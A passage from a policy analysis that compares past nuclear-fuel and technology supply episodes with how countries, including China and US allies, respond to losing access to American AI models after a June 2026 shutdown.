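The enrichment case gives some support to the first view. Cheap fuel discouraged a joint European plant in the 1950s. When Sweden left Eurodif in 1974, it had already contracted for enough enrichment from the United States and the Soviet Union, although SIPRI thinks doubts about the growth of Sweden's nuclear industry were probably the main reason it left. These customers mainly wanted electricity. The first view does not hold for France, which wanted a bomb and built its plant while American fuel was cheap. India likewise wanted its own rocket engine, and kept working on one after Russia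 withdrew the technology.

China's AI companies look more like the French case, but they are not a clean test. Several had their own models before OpenAI's block, which suggests that access had not stopped them from building. But OpenAI had never officially supported China, so Chinese companies could never rely on its service. China also has a large domestic market, plenty of engineers and a government that wants independence, so its companies might have built models even if their access to American ones had been secure.

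On the second view, access also helps rivals. Uranium enrichment cannot test that claim, because a power company that buys enriched uranium learns nothing about how to enrich it. Supplying a rival is riskier in AI than it was with nuclear fuel because the rival can distill the model. The bans did not stop Chinese laboratories from copying Claude, though they may have made copying more expensive. The capability gap between American and Chinese models has not clearly tracked the bans either.

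Allied countries offer a better test, because most of them had dependable access until June 2026. Few had tried to match the leading American models, which fits the first view, but this may simply be because hardly any of them have the money and chips to do so. Nolan cites an Epoch AI estimate that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power.

The useful evidence will therefore be how these countries change their plans. If India creates its proposed fund, or European governments pay for large training runs they had not planned before June, the shutdown will have pushed customers to build their own models. If they mostly buy from Mistral and Cohere, or adapt Chinese open-weight models, it will have moved them to other suppliers. That would be closer to what happened to American satellite makers when competitors began to sell "ITAR-free" satellites.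 Media scholar Ethan Zuckerman thinks some governments are already considering models built on Chinese open-source code (UMass Amherst, *Ethan Zuckerman*).

Building AI at home would not immediately end a country's dependence on foreign suppliers. The Logic reported that Canada set aside C$240 million so that Cohere could buy computing power in a new Canadian data centre. An American company, CoreWeave, is building the data centre.
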